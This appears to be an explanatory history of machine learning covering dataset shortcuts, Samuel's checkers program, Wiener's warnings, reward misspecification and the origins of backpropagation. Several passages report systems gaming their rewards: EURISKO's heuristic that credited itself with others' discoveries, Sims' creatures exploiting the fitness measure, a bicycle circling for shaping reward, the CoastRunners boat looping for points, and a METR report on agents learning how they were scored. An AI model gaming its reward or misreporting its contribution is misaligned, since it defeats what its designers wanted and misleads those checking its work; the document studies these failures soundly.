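The report attributed some of the errors to "over-training". The program had adjusted its weights until it made no mistakes on the training pictures, including very poor examples of their class. An appendix complains that each company seemed to choose its test photographs according to the peculiarities of its device, "since good results promote any program". The contractor asked for a common collection of photographs, covering different seasons, surroundings and film quality, on which all devices could compete. None of this involves the weather, but it shows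 that people in the field were worried about unrepresentative photographs in 1966.

Branwen concludes that the failure probably never happened. He also doubts that some other Army project could be the source, partly because tanks do not seem to have been a major concern of early neural network research. The 1966 report weakens that last argument because it describes a second tank detector and stayed out of public view for almost forty years. Another project could have failed without leaving a public trace. But there is no record of such a failure, and the only person who claimed to be the story's source described a question rather than a result. There is no evidence for the usual version of the story, with its Pentagon tests and failed demonstrations.

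### Bach chorales and insects in alcohol

In an interview published in 2011, Minsky told the version with the two rolls of film, set at an unnamed American research institution. Just before it, he told a similar story that he had taken part in. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish scores of Bach's chorales from scores of chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that one set had single whole notes in the bottom corner of the page, while the other usually had four quarter notes there. The friend checked the data and told him he had guessed right.

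The chorale story is better evidence than the tank story, because Minsky described what he saw and did. But he was recalling events from decades earlier, did not name the friend, and contradicted himself about which corner it was. Looking through the scores could show that the notes in the corner separated the two sets, but not that the perceptron relied on them. Minsky also told the tank story as fact in the same interview, so he may not have been careful about the accuracy of his anecdotes.

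Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, has described a much firmer case from his group's project to recognize 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials, sorted into boxes by class, and student workers photographed them in alcohol, one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most influence the answer, showed that it was relying on the bubbles rather than the insects.

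The same thing happened in the tank story. Each class was photographed on its own day, so each had its own accidental background. Dietterich knew the legend, and wrote that he was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book". He advised randomizing the order of the photographs even when there is no obvious reason to. Shuffling the vials would have spread each day's bubbles over all the classes, even if no one had thought of bubbles.

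### How much accuracy falls on another collection

An anecdote can show that a shortcut occurred, but not how common shortcuts are. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) measured differences between the picture collections that researchers used at the time. They trained a program to identify which of twelve collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Part of this was unsurprising, since some collections had more city scenes and others more countryside. But even when the program saw only cropped pictures of cars, it picked the right one of five collections 61% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

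They then trained a classifier on each of six collections to find pictures containing a car, and tested it on all six. The score was average precision. The classifier ranks the test pictures from most to least likely to contain a car. At each picture that does contain one, the researcher works out what share of the pictures so far have cars, and then averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 100. A random one would score about 5 here, because 50 of every 1,050 test pictures had cars. These are some of the results:

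| Trained on | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on PASCAL | Tested on SUN09 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 36.0 | 11.4 |
| PASCAL | 43.9 | 35.2 | 10.1 |
| SUN09 | 14.6 | 16.3 | 28.2 |
| Caltech-101 | 33.1 | 19.5 | 7.5 |

In the first row, the ImageNet classifier's score falls from 57.4 on its own collection to 36.0 on PASCAL. This often-quoted fall shows mainly that PASCAL's pictures were harder, because the classifier trained on PASCAL scored only 35.2 there. Comparing scores within a column avoids the problem of differing difficulty, because every classifier then faces the same test. On SUN09, the classifier trained on that collection scored 28.2 and the ImageNet one 11.4, and that gap does reflect a difference between the collections. The Caltech-101 classifier is the extreme case, scoring 96.9 on its own collection but much lower than the locally trained classifier on each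 of the other three in the table.

Across all six collections, classifiers scored an average of 53.4 when tested on the collection they were trained on and 27.5 when tested on the others. Torralba and Efros suggest several causes besides the choice of scenes. Photographers tend to take similar pictures of the same object, and people who label pictures define categories differently. The pictures without cars also matter, since a classifier learns only to separate cars from whatever else its collection contains. When they pooled the car-free pictures from all six collections and used them in the test, performance on three popular collections fell by about 20%.

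Researchers have to examine a classifier's inner workings to learn which features it uses, because a lower score on another collection doesn't reveal them. Branwen reports that Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) did this for two classifiers trained on PASCAL pictures. One, of an older type, recognized horses by a copyright mark on the photographs. The other, a neural network, used the horse itself, though it may have recognized aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them.

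Another famous example is a network that was deliberately trained to distinguish wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues, who described it in 2016, wanted to test whether people would notice the problem with the help of LIME, a tool that marks the parts of a picture that led to a classifier's answer. Almost all of them did, and their trust in the classifier dropped. By June 2017 an online article was presenting the network as one that had learned the wrong thing by accident. In this case the original paper is easy to find, so anyone can check that the flaw was deliberate.

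### Do modern networks still fail this way?

Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real but argues that the tank story exaggerates it. Writing about the image networks of 2017, Branwen gives several reasons why one would be unlikely to reach the field as a mere brightness detector:

- Developers usually standardize the brightness of pictures before training.
- They also train on altered copies, which they crop, flip, darken or recolour at random.
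- Networks for images have small filters that respond to edges and shapes more readily than to overall brightness.
- Most start from weights trained on a million or more varied pictures, where no single trick works for every category.
- Saliency maps would show that the network was not looking at the tank.

Together these make a strong case about brightness, but most of them offer little protection against other shortcuts. A copyright mark, for example, has edges and a shape, and it remains visible after darkening and often after cropping. Starting with a network that recognizes objects well may even make it easier to learn an irrelevant object that appears with the label. Saliency maps are the most general safeguard on the list, but someone has to decide to make one. That is how the bubbles in Dietterich's photographs were found.

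Medical images are a harder test of the argument, because doctors and hospitals mark them for reasons connected with the diagnosis. In 2017 Dan Piponi described a network built to diagnose injuries from X-rays. The network used annotations on the X-rays to identify the hospital, which helped predict the injury because hospitals specialize in different injuries. Piponi's first-hand account is brief and gives no figures, but the mechanism is clear. The network's advantage would disappear at a new hospital, or if an existing one started treating different patients.

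Two more cases involve skin cancer classifiers. Dermatologists tend to put a ruler beside a spot only if it worries them, and the developers of one classifier told reporters that it was more likely to call a spot malignant when the picture included a ruler. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial network on photographs of the same spots before and after highlighting them with a purple skin marker. The marks raised the network's estimated probability that a spot was malignant.

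Branwen doubts that either case is a true failure. A ruler or a purple mark is useful evidence that a doctor was concerned, and the shortcut could continue to work where doctors keep measuring the spots that worry them. But a doctor consults the network for a second opinion, and a score that rises because of the doctor's ruler partly repeats the doctor's own opinion. The reported accuracy is also weak evidence of how well the network would work for people who photograph their own skin without a ruler. A similar problem affected the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had given them extra care. Branwen recommends field trials that follow every patient to a confirmed diagnosis, which would settle how much such cues matter.

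Branwen's strongest argument is that if dataset bias were so serious and common, critics should be able to name many systems that it made useless in practice, instead of repeating a story from the 1960s. Several later studies tested networks on new pictures and found only a small drop in accuracy, and the networks that did better on the old pictures usually did better on the new ones too. People also found many of the known shortcuts before anyone relied on the systems. In a competition to identify fish from photographs taken on boats, for example, one contestant's network solved the task almost at once and then failed on the organizers' validation pictures, because it could predict the fish from the boat.

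A diagnostic network can harm patients without being useless if it is right somewhat less often at a new hospital, and its developers may never learn of the problem. Accuracy can also mislead when the two classes of picture come from different sources. In 2016 Wu and Zhang reported that a network could tell criminals from other people by their ID photographs. After heavy criticism they explained that the criminals' photographs were government-issued, while most of the others came from organizations such as law firms and estate agents, which had taken them for their websites. Nobody has shown that the network relied on this difference, but its high accuracy on these photographs doesn't rule that out.

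Branwen adds that dataset bias tends to correct itself, because a system's mistakes in use become examples for its next round of training. This works when somebody discovers the mistakes. When the experimental vehicle ALVINN reached a bridge, it lost the grass it was steering by and drifted off the road, an error that was obvious at once. If a skin classifier labels a dangerous spot "harmless", the doctor may not take a sample, and the error may go undiscovered for months or years. Meanwhile, the photograph could go back into the training data with the wrong label.

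## Programs that learn from play and reward

A skin classifier learns from photographs that someone has labelled, but a program that plays a game has only the final result, with no labels showing whether most of its moves were good. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published a way for a program to learn despite this. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that his program needed only eight or ten hours of play to become better at checkers than he was.

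### Look-ahead and the scoring formula

Samuel estimated that following every line of play to the end would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three billion choices a second. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored each position it reached. It looked further, up to 20 moves, when the players were about to exchange pieces, because a score taken in the middle of an exchange is misleading. The program usually took about 30 seconds to choose a move.

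The score was a weighted sum, like the perceptron's:

score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x measured some feature of the position, such as how freely one side could move compared with the other. Samuel had written 38 of these terms. The program used 16 at a time and regularly replaced the least useful with one of the 22 in reserve.

The program judged each move by assuming that a sensible opponent would choose the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +20 and −7, and another allows replies that lead to +4 and +3. The first move is worth −7 and the second +3, so the program plays the second, even though the first could lead to the highest score. The program repeated this reasoning back through all the moves it had looked at to get a "backed-up" score for the current position.

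### Learning from a later score

A score taken directly from the formula is only a rough guess. A backed-up score is usually a better one, because it takes into account captures that the formula alone would miss. Samuel's idea was to adjust the weights until the formula's score for a position resembled the score found further ahead. After each pair of moves, the program calculated

delta = backed-up score of the new position − score of the old position

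If delta is positive, the formula rated the old position too low. The program should then give more weight to the terms that counted in the position's favour and less to those that counted against it. The principle is close to Widrow and Hoff's version of least squares, except that the program supplies its own target.

Samuel did not change the weights directly. For each term, the program kept a number C between −1 and 1, which recorded how well the sign of the term's contribution had agreed with the sign of delta:

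new C = old C + (a − old C)/N

Here a is 1 if the signs agreed on this move and −1 if they did not. N is 16 at first and rises in steps to 256, so a single move counts for less as experience accumulates. The term with the largest C gets the top weight. Any other term's weight depends on how many whole times its C goes into the largest. If it goes once, the term gets half the top weight; if twice, a quarter; and if three times, an eighth.

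Suppose a program has only two adjustable terms and a top weight of 16. Each side has the same number of pieces, and the program scores the position at −4. After the next pair of moves, the backed-up score is +7, so delta is +11.

| | Centre control | Mobility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value in the old position | −1 | +3 |
| Old C | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Old weight | 16 | 4 |
| Contribution to the old score | −16 | +12 |
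| Same sign as delta? | No | Yes |
| New C | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| New weight | 16 | 8 |

Before the correction, 0.20 went into 0.56 twice. Now 0.25 goes into 0.46 only once, so the weight of mobility doubles. With the new weights, the old position scores −16 + 24 = +8, much closer to +7.

The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta switched to Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost several times, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it unstuck. After 28 games, the people who played against the program called it a better-than-average player.

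### What went wrong

An earlier version of the program, which learned by storing positions with their backed-up scores, had trouble choosing between winning moves. Two kings against one is almost always a win, so once the program had stored enough of these positions, every move it considered led to a winning score. Only one of those moves might lead directly to the win, and the scores did not favor it. Samuel gave the program what he called a "sense of direction" by shrinking the score slightly for every move it had to travel back. If a win is worth 100 and each move subtracts 1, a win in three moves is worth 97 and a win in nine is worth 91, so the program takes the quicker one. When the program is losing, the same rule makes it choose a loss in nine moves (−91) over a loss in three (−97). Several of Samuel's early attempts at learning had failed because they did not handle this problem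 properly.

The weights also oscillated. The program had been comparing each new score with one saved before its latest correction, so part of delta came from the change in weights and not from the game. Samuel compared this to an electrical circuit that becomes unstable because its feedback arrives late. To remedy it, he had the program rescore the old position after every correction. Even then, at least 20 different terms held the top weight during the first 28 games, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed.

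A third fault was that opponents' bad play often led the program to make the wrong adjustments. When an opponent blundered, the program's position improved and delta was positive, even if the old score had been sound. The program then rewarded terms that had nothing to do with the improvement. Samuel limited the corrections it made when delta was positive. If the old score was negative, for example, it now adjusted only the terms that had counted in the position's favour. In the invented example, C for centre control would stay at 0.56, 0.25 would still go into it twice, and the weight of mobility would not change.

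The program also credited the wrong positions. It ignored small values of delta, so it learned mostly from positions that allowed a spectacular capture and little from the quiet moves that set it up. Samuel had the program wait until the changes since an earlier position added up to a noticeable amount, and then correct that position's score.

With these and other changes, Alpha's record against Beta over a 28-game series went from 16 wins and 12 losses to 18 wins, 4 losses and 6 draws. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula during part of the second. That error was an ordinary fault, whereas the other problems were unintended outcomes that arose while the program was following its rules exactly.

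### The one weight the program could not change

Samuel kept piece advantage separate from the 16 adjustable terms. He fixed its sign and size by hand, counting a king as one and a half ordinary pieces, and the program could not alter it. He called it "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". With the sign reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and practice would make it better at that game. Nothing else in the learning rule favours winning over losing, because the rule makes early scores agree with later ones and would do so equally well for either game.

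Piece advantage was itself a proxy for winning. A player wins at checkers when the opponent cannot move, usually because the opponent has no pieces left. The program checked for wins separately, but most of its look-ahead stopped long before the end of the game, so in practice it learned to predict and gain an advantage in pieces.

Samuel acknowledged in a footnote that his argument had a gap, because a formula could agree perfectly with its later scores and still be worthless. If it counted the squares on the board, every position would score 64, delta would always be zero, and the program would have nothing to correct. Samuel wrote that the fixed piece term prevented this, but it only makes the problem less likely, because the adjustable terms could in principle combine to cancel the piece term. When Alpha got worse with practice, Samuel assumed that it had reached a set of weights that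 any small change would make worse, although better sets existed. It may instead have drifted towards scores that agreed with one another but had little to do with winning.

The contests between Alpha and Beta tied learning partly to real results, but the program stopped unfinished games after 70 moves and judged from the position who was ahead. It is more reliable to set the value of the final position by the actual result, so that every earlier score is based on a real win or loss. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon did this in the 1990s. It learned from as many as 1.5 million games against itself and played nearly as well as the best humans.

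### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), based on a lecture from December 1959, used IBM's checkers programs to dispute the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, and people who had played it found its tactics original. Wiener concluded that people do not fully control the learning machines they make.

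Two of his examples concern goals. He expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to practise on a war game with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. The other example is a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum output. The unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

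Both examples also depend on the machine's speed. People can correct a machine only if they find out in time what it is doing, and it may act much faster than they can follow. Wiener therefore advised making sure in advance that the purpose put into the machine is the one people really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. According to the excerpts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing that has not been put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man, and Burck (1964), in *Will the computer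 outwit man?*, reports that he still insisted a machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how to proceed.

Samuel was right that his program had no will, but a machine can produce unwanted results without one. The bottle factory fills the warehouse because its owner asked for as many bottles as possible. Samuel's own paper contains another example, in which someone enters the piece term with the wrong sign and gets a program that plays to lose. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true in both cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is what the person wanted.

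Samuel's argument about control was stronger than Wiener's. He still controlled his program after it had learned, since he could inspect its weights, restore an earlier version or switch it off. An owner who does not look into the warehouse for six months is partly to blame for what goes wrong there. But Samuel's explanation of the program's strength supports Wiener's case. He told Burck that it beat him because it was fast and accurate enough to do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Nobody can check such an analysis before the machine acts on it, and Wiener was thinking about missiles, where a mistake could do far more harm than losing a game of checkers.

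Samuel and Wiener agreed more than their tone suggests. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, but he agreed with the paper's conclusion that the dangers of machines come from human stupidity and shortcomings. Wiener still held something like this view when he told U.S. News & World Report, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. Both men blamed people for specifying the wrong thing, but they disagreed about how often people would do so and whether they would notice in time.

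### A rule that took credit for others' discoveries

Later programs show how easily even a careful designer can specify the wrong thing. Around 1980, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote EURISKO, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to explore subjects such as mathematics and circuit design. It could also write new heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical "worth" that rose when it helped produce a valuable discovery, and EURISKO used heuristics with high worth more often.

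In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes a program that rewarded heuristics with credit for discoveries. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and at first he could not see why. He then found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received credit without discovering anything.

Lenat had trouble preventing this because heuristics could change almost any part of the program, including a safeguard. He eventually put a small part of the code where they could not modify it. Samuel had protected the piece term in the same way. Unlike the tank story, this account comes first-hand from Lenat, who wrote the program and found the problem.

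Lenat sometimes wanted EURISKO to exploit rules in this way. He used it to design fleets for a national tournament of a science-fiction war game, and won in 1981 with a large number of slow ships that no experienced player would have chosen. The organizers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982 with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships. This closely resembles Wiener's victory on points, but the ships were imaginary and Lenat wanted only to win the tournament.

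### Creatures that fell over

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated animals made of jointed blocks. The computer generated a few hundred of them at random, tested each one, kept the best and replaced the rest with altered or combined copies of those it kept. After dozens of generations, many of the creatures could swim, crawl or hop convincingly.

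On land, creatures were rewarded for their speed over the ground during the test, so a tall creature could score well by toppling over. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such episodes to which Sims contributed, reports that some creatures grew tall and rigid and somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. Sims solved this by switching off every creature's muscles and letting it collapse before the test began, so that it had no height left to fall from. In water, creatures could gain speed by swimming in circles, and Sims could reward straight swimming by instead measuring the greatest distance they reached from the starting point.

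Sims also warned that evolution would find any error in the simulated physics that gave a creature free energy. Such an error is an ordinary programming fault, but the reward produces the behaviour that exploits it. Selection for speed favours any creature that happens to move in a way that triggers the error, whereas a creature designed by hand might never have moved that way.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

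In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over time. A reward only for reaching the goal would have been of little use, because a program that keeps falling over never gets there. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards along the way, a technique called shaping.

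In the first experiments, the program received a reward for riding the bicycle towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. Suppose the reward is one point per metre of progress. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer to the goal on one half of each lap and loses the same distance on the other half. The program earns about 60 points per lap because it loses none for riding away. After 17 laps it has about 1,020 points, more than it could earn by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling indefinitely. Circling also helps keep a bicycle stable.

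Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures like this one to a common cause and showed how to avoid them. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays only for changes in it. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less than earlier ones. For the bicycle, Φ can be minus the distance to the goal. If γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, half a lap towards the goal earns 60 points, the other half costs 60, and circling gains nothing.

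The exact argument works for any potential. When the program adds up the extra rewards over T steps, with each later reward discounted by another factor of γ, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Fᵀ₋₁ = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

As the ride gets longer, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and only −Φ(start) remains. That amount is the same however the program rides, so the extra reward can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. This guarantee covers only the added reward, so if the original reward is a poor proxy, this kind of shaping will not correct it.

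Ng and colleagues also cite a personal communication about a simulated soccer player that was rewarded for touching the ball. It learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate to touch it as often as possible.

### A boat that never finished the race

The bicycle's designers had written their own reward, but OpenAI used the score from an existing video game as the reward. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a program they trained to score as high as possible in CoastRunners, a boat race. Human players generally try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

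The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets over and over, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way along the course. On average it scored about 20% more than human players, without finishing the race.

This was excellent play by the game's score, so a test that used the same score would have counted it as a success. A bank has the same problem when it tests its formula on its own officers' approvals. The score had worked well enough for people because they already knew they were supposed to finish the race. Clark and Amodei suggested letting programs learn from demonstrations or human feedback, and human ratings later became a common reward for training language models.

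These cases don't show how often rewards go wrong, because researchers are more likely to write about a reward that failed than about one that worked. They do show that experienced people with very simple goals chose rewards that went wrong, which supports Wiener on how easily people specify the wrong thing. They favour Samuel on whether people notice in time, because the makers could watch the behaviour on a screen, see that it was absurd and start again. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents and reported in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how they were scored.

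## Networks with hidden layers, and a car that followed the grass

Samuel's checkers program had to work out which earlier positions deserved credit when a game went well. A neural network with several layers of weights poses a similar problem, because a wrong answer could come from a weight in any layer. A layer of units between the input and the output is called a hidden layer, and the training data don't specify what its units should do. Widrow gave up neural networks in the 1960s because his group never found a general rule for solving this problem.

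### Exclusive-or with a hidden layer

A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, but three units can. Two hidden units each receive the sum of the inputs, x₁ + x₂. The first, h₁, fires if the sum exceeds 0.5, and the second, h₂, fires if it exceeds 1.5. The output unit fires if h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
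| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first hidden unit computes OR and the second computes AND, so the output unit fires when one input or the other is on, but not both. The two cases that no straight line could separate from the rest now have the same hidden values, 1 for OR and 0 for AND, so the output unit can treat them as one case.

A person who already knew the answer chose these weights. Rosenblatt's rule could not have found them, because it corrects a unit by the difference between its label and its output, and the hidden units have no labels. Suppose that h₂ has a threshold of 2.5 instead of 1.5, so that it never fires. The network then wrongly answers 1 when both inputs are on. Making h₂ fire in this case would correct the answer, and so would keeping h₁ from firing. But raising the threshold of h₁ until it stopped firing in this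 case would cause two new mistakes, because h₁ would no longer fire when only one input is on. Rosenblatt's rule provides no way to tell which change is better.

Trying small changes to the threshold of h₂ doesn't help either, because the network's outputs change only in jumps, like the bank's count of wrong predictions.

### Sending the error backwards

The way out is to use units whose output changes smoothly, so that a small change in any weight has a small, calculable effect on the loss. The simplest example is a chain of two linear units, which only multiply:

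h = w₁ × x

y = w₂ × h

loss = ½ × (y − target)²

Let the input x be 1, the target 1 and both weights 0.5. Then h is 0.5, y is 0.25, and y − target is −0.75.

The chain rule of calculus gives the effect of a weight on the loss by multiplying the rates of change along the path between them. The loss changes by y − target for each unit of change in y, and y changes by h for each unit of change in w₂. For w₂, the rate is therefore

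(y − target) × h = −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375

The path from w₁ has one more step. A change in w₁ alters h by x times as much, and a change in h alters y by w₂ times as much:

(y − target) × w₂ × x = −0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.375

Both rates are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent adds 0.0375 to each weight, bringing both to 0.5375. The output rises from 0.25 to 0.289, and the loss falls from 0.281 to 0.253.

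The calculation for w₁ passes the output error back through w₂, which is why the method is called backpropagation. In a larger network, each hidden unit adds up the errors from all the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. Hidden units have no labels to compare their outputs with, so the method uses this sum instead.

A chain of linear units is only an illustration, since it multiplies the input by w₁ × w₂, which a single unit could do. To compute something like exclusive-or, the hidden units must apply a nonlinear function to their weighted sum, s. A common choice is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It resembles a smoothed threshold, and backpropagation also multiplies by its slope.

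Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, backpropagation is not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists. If both weights in the chain start at zero, both rates are zero and the weights never change, even though setting them to 1 would give a perfect answer. Programmers therefore start with small random weights.

### Who deserves the credit

Control theorists, who study how to steer machines and processes, used much the same backward calculation by the early 1960s. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa described an efficient general version in a master's thesis in Finnish, without referring to neural networks. Finding the rates by changing each weight separately and rerunning the network would take thousands of runs for even a small network, but Linnainmaa's method gets them all from one backward pass that takes about as much computation as one forward pass, as *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning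 Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) explains.

Paul Werbos described the method in a 1974 dissertation that also discussed neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the paper that made the method famous. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery, and few people appreciated Werbos's work until Parker found it. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) attributes much of the method's spread to the books that James McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1986 and 1987.

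The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has long objected that the usual histories neglect the earlier inventors. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), he writes that Linnainmaa was apparently the first to describe the method explicitly and that Werbos was the first to apply it efficiently to neural networks, in 1981. He credits the 1986 paper with popularizing the method and showing by experiment that useful features can emerge in hidden layers.

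Hinton's account is close to this. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), he agreed that many people had invented backpropagation before 1986. He said the 1986 paper's contribution was to show that it could learn representations, which interested psychologists and eventually AI researchers. The two men agree on most of the dates but differ over how much credit each step deserves. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, writes that Linnainmaa has "priority but no paternity", because his thesis went unpublished and had no influence on neural network research. Werbos came slightly later but has a better claim to paternity. By Liu's account, he worked out the method in 1971, struggled for a decade to publish it, and then saw many neural network researchers take it up.

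The argument intensified when Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* credits them with "foundational discoveries and inventions" that enable machine learning with neural networks. Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, questioned the award to Hinton but welcomed that week's chemistry prize, half of which went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold. In a 2024 mailing-list thread, *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, the neural network researcher Stephen Grossberg complained that both physics laureates had won for models they did not discover. Someone replied that Hinton's prize was for the Boltzmann machine, a different kind of network, not for backpropagation. If so, the claims of Linnainmaa and Werbos have little bearing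 on whether he deserved it.

Schmidhuber went furthest, calling the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a message to the thread *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025). He accused the laureates of republishing methods that Ivakhnenko in Ukraine and Amari in Japan had developed in the 1960s and 1970s. He allowed that the original omission may have been unintentional, but considered it deliberate once later surveys still left the earlier authors out. The history of backpropagation, at least, points to repeated independent discovery, which is not plagiarism. Schmidhuber's better point is that someone who rediscovers a method should still cite its earlier inventors after learning of them.

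### A network that steered a van

Features that emerge in a hidden layer are easiest to see in a network small enough to draw. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). It steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van full of computers.

The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1988), had 29 hidden units and learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. One input indicated whether the road in the previous picture was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and one output had to indicate the same for the current picture. This rarely changes from one picture to the next, so the network could have scored well by copying the input to the output. Pomerleau foresaw this and set that input at random during early training. The finished network drove the van at half a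 metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

The version in Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), was simpler. A video camera supplied a picture of 30 by 32 points, or 960 inputs. These fed four hidden units, which fed 30 output units, for a total of 3,960 weights. Each output unit stood for a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right.

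The training target was a smooth hill of values centred on the right direction. An output unit d places away from the centre had the target

e^(−d²/10)

which is 1 at the centre, 0.90 one place away and 0.67 two places away. Two slightly different pictures of a road then call for only slightly different outputs. When Pomerleau instead asked for a single active unit, the average steering error was 34% higher.

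Even a network with no hidden layer could steer fairly well on a narrow path, where the road is one large bright region. On a highway, where the useful features are thin painted lines, networks with fewer than four hidden units did noticeably worse. Using more than four brought no real improvement, because the extra units duplicated others.

Generating the pictures of simulated roads took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on gentle bends failed on sharp ones. Pomerleau therefore had the network learn from a human driver, using the camera picture as the input and the driver's current steering direction as the label. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he reported that about five minutes of driving was enough to train the network. By the time of the thesis, it took about four.

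### Recovering from mistakes nobody made

Training data from a good driver don't include recovery from mistakes. The driver keeps the van near the middle of the road, so there are no pictures from half a metre too far left and no steering labels for getting back. When the network drives and makes a small error, the next picture is unlike any it was trained on. Its next steering direction is then likely to be worse, and the van can drift further from familiar views.

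Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose. Someone would have had to switch off learning each time the van left its lane and switch it on again for the return, or the network would have learned to swerve off the road too. Swerving would also have been dangerous in traffic.

He made artificial examples instead. For every camera picture, the computer produced 14 altered ones, showing the road as it would appear if the van were up to 0.6 metres to one side and pointing up to 6 degrees off course. Each needed a new label. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was aiming for a point two to three seconds ahead and calculated the curve that would take the displaced van to the same point. Its radius is

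r = (l² + d²) / 2d

where l is the distance to look ahead and d is how far to the side of the target the van would end up by driving straight on. If the target is 20 metres ahead and d is half a metre, the radius is about 400 metres, a gentle correction.

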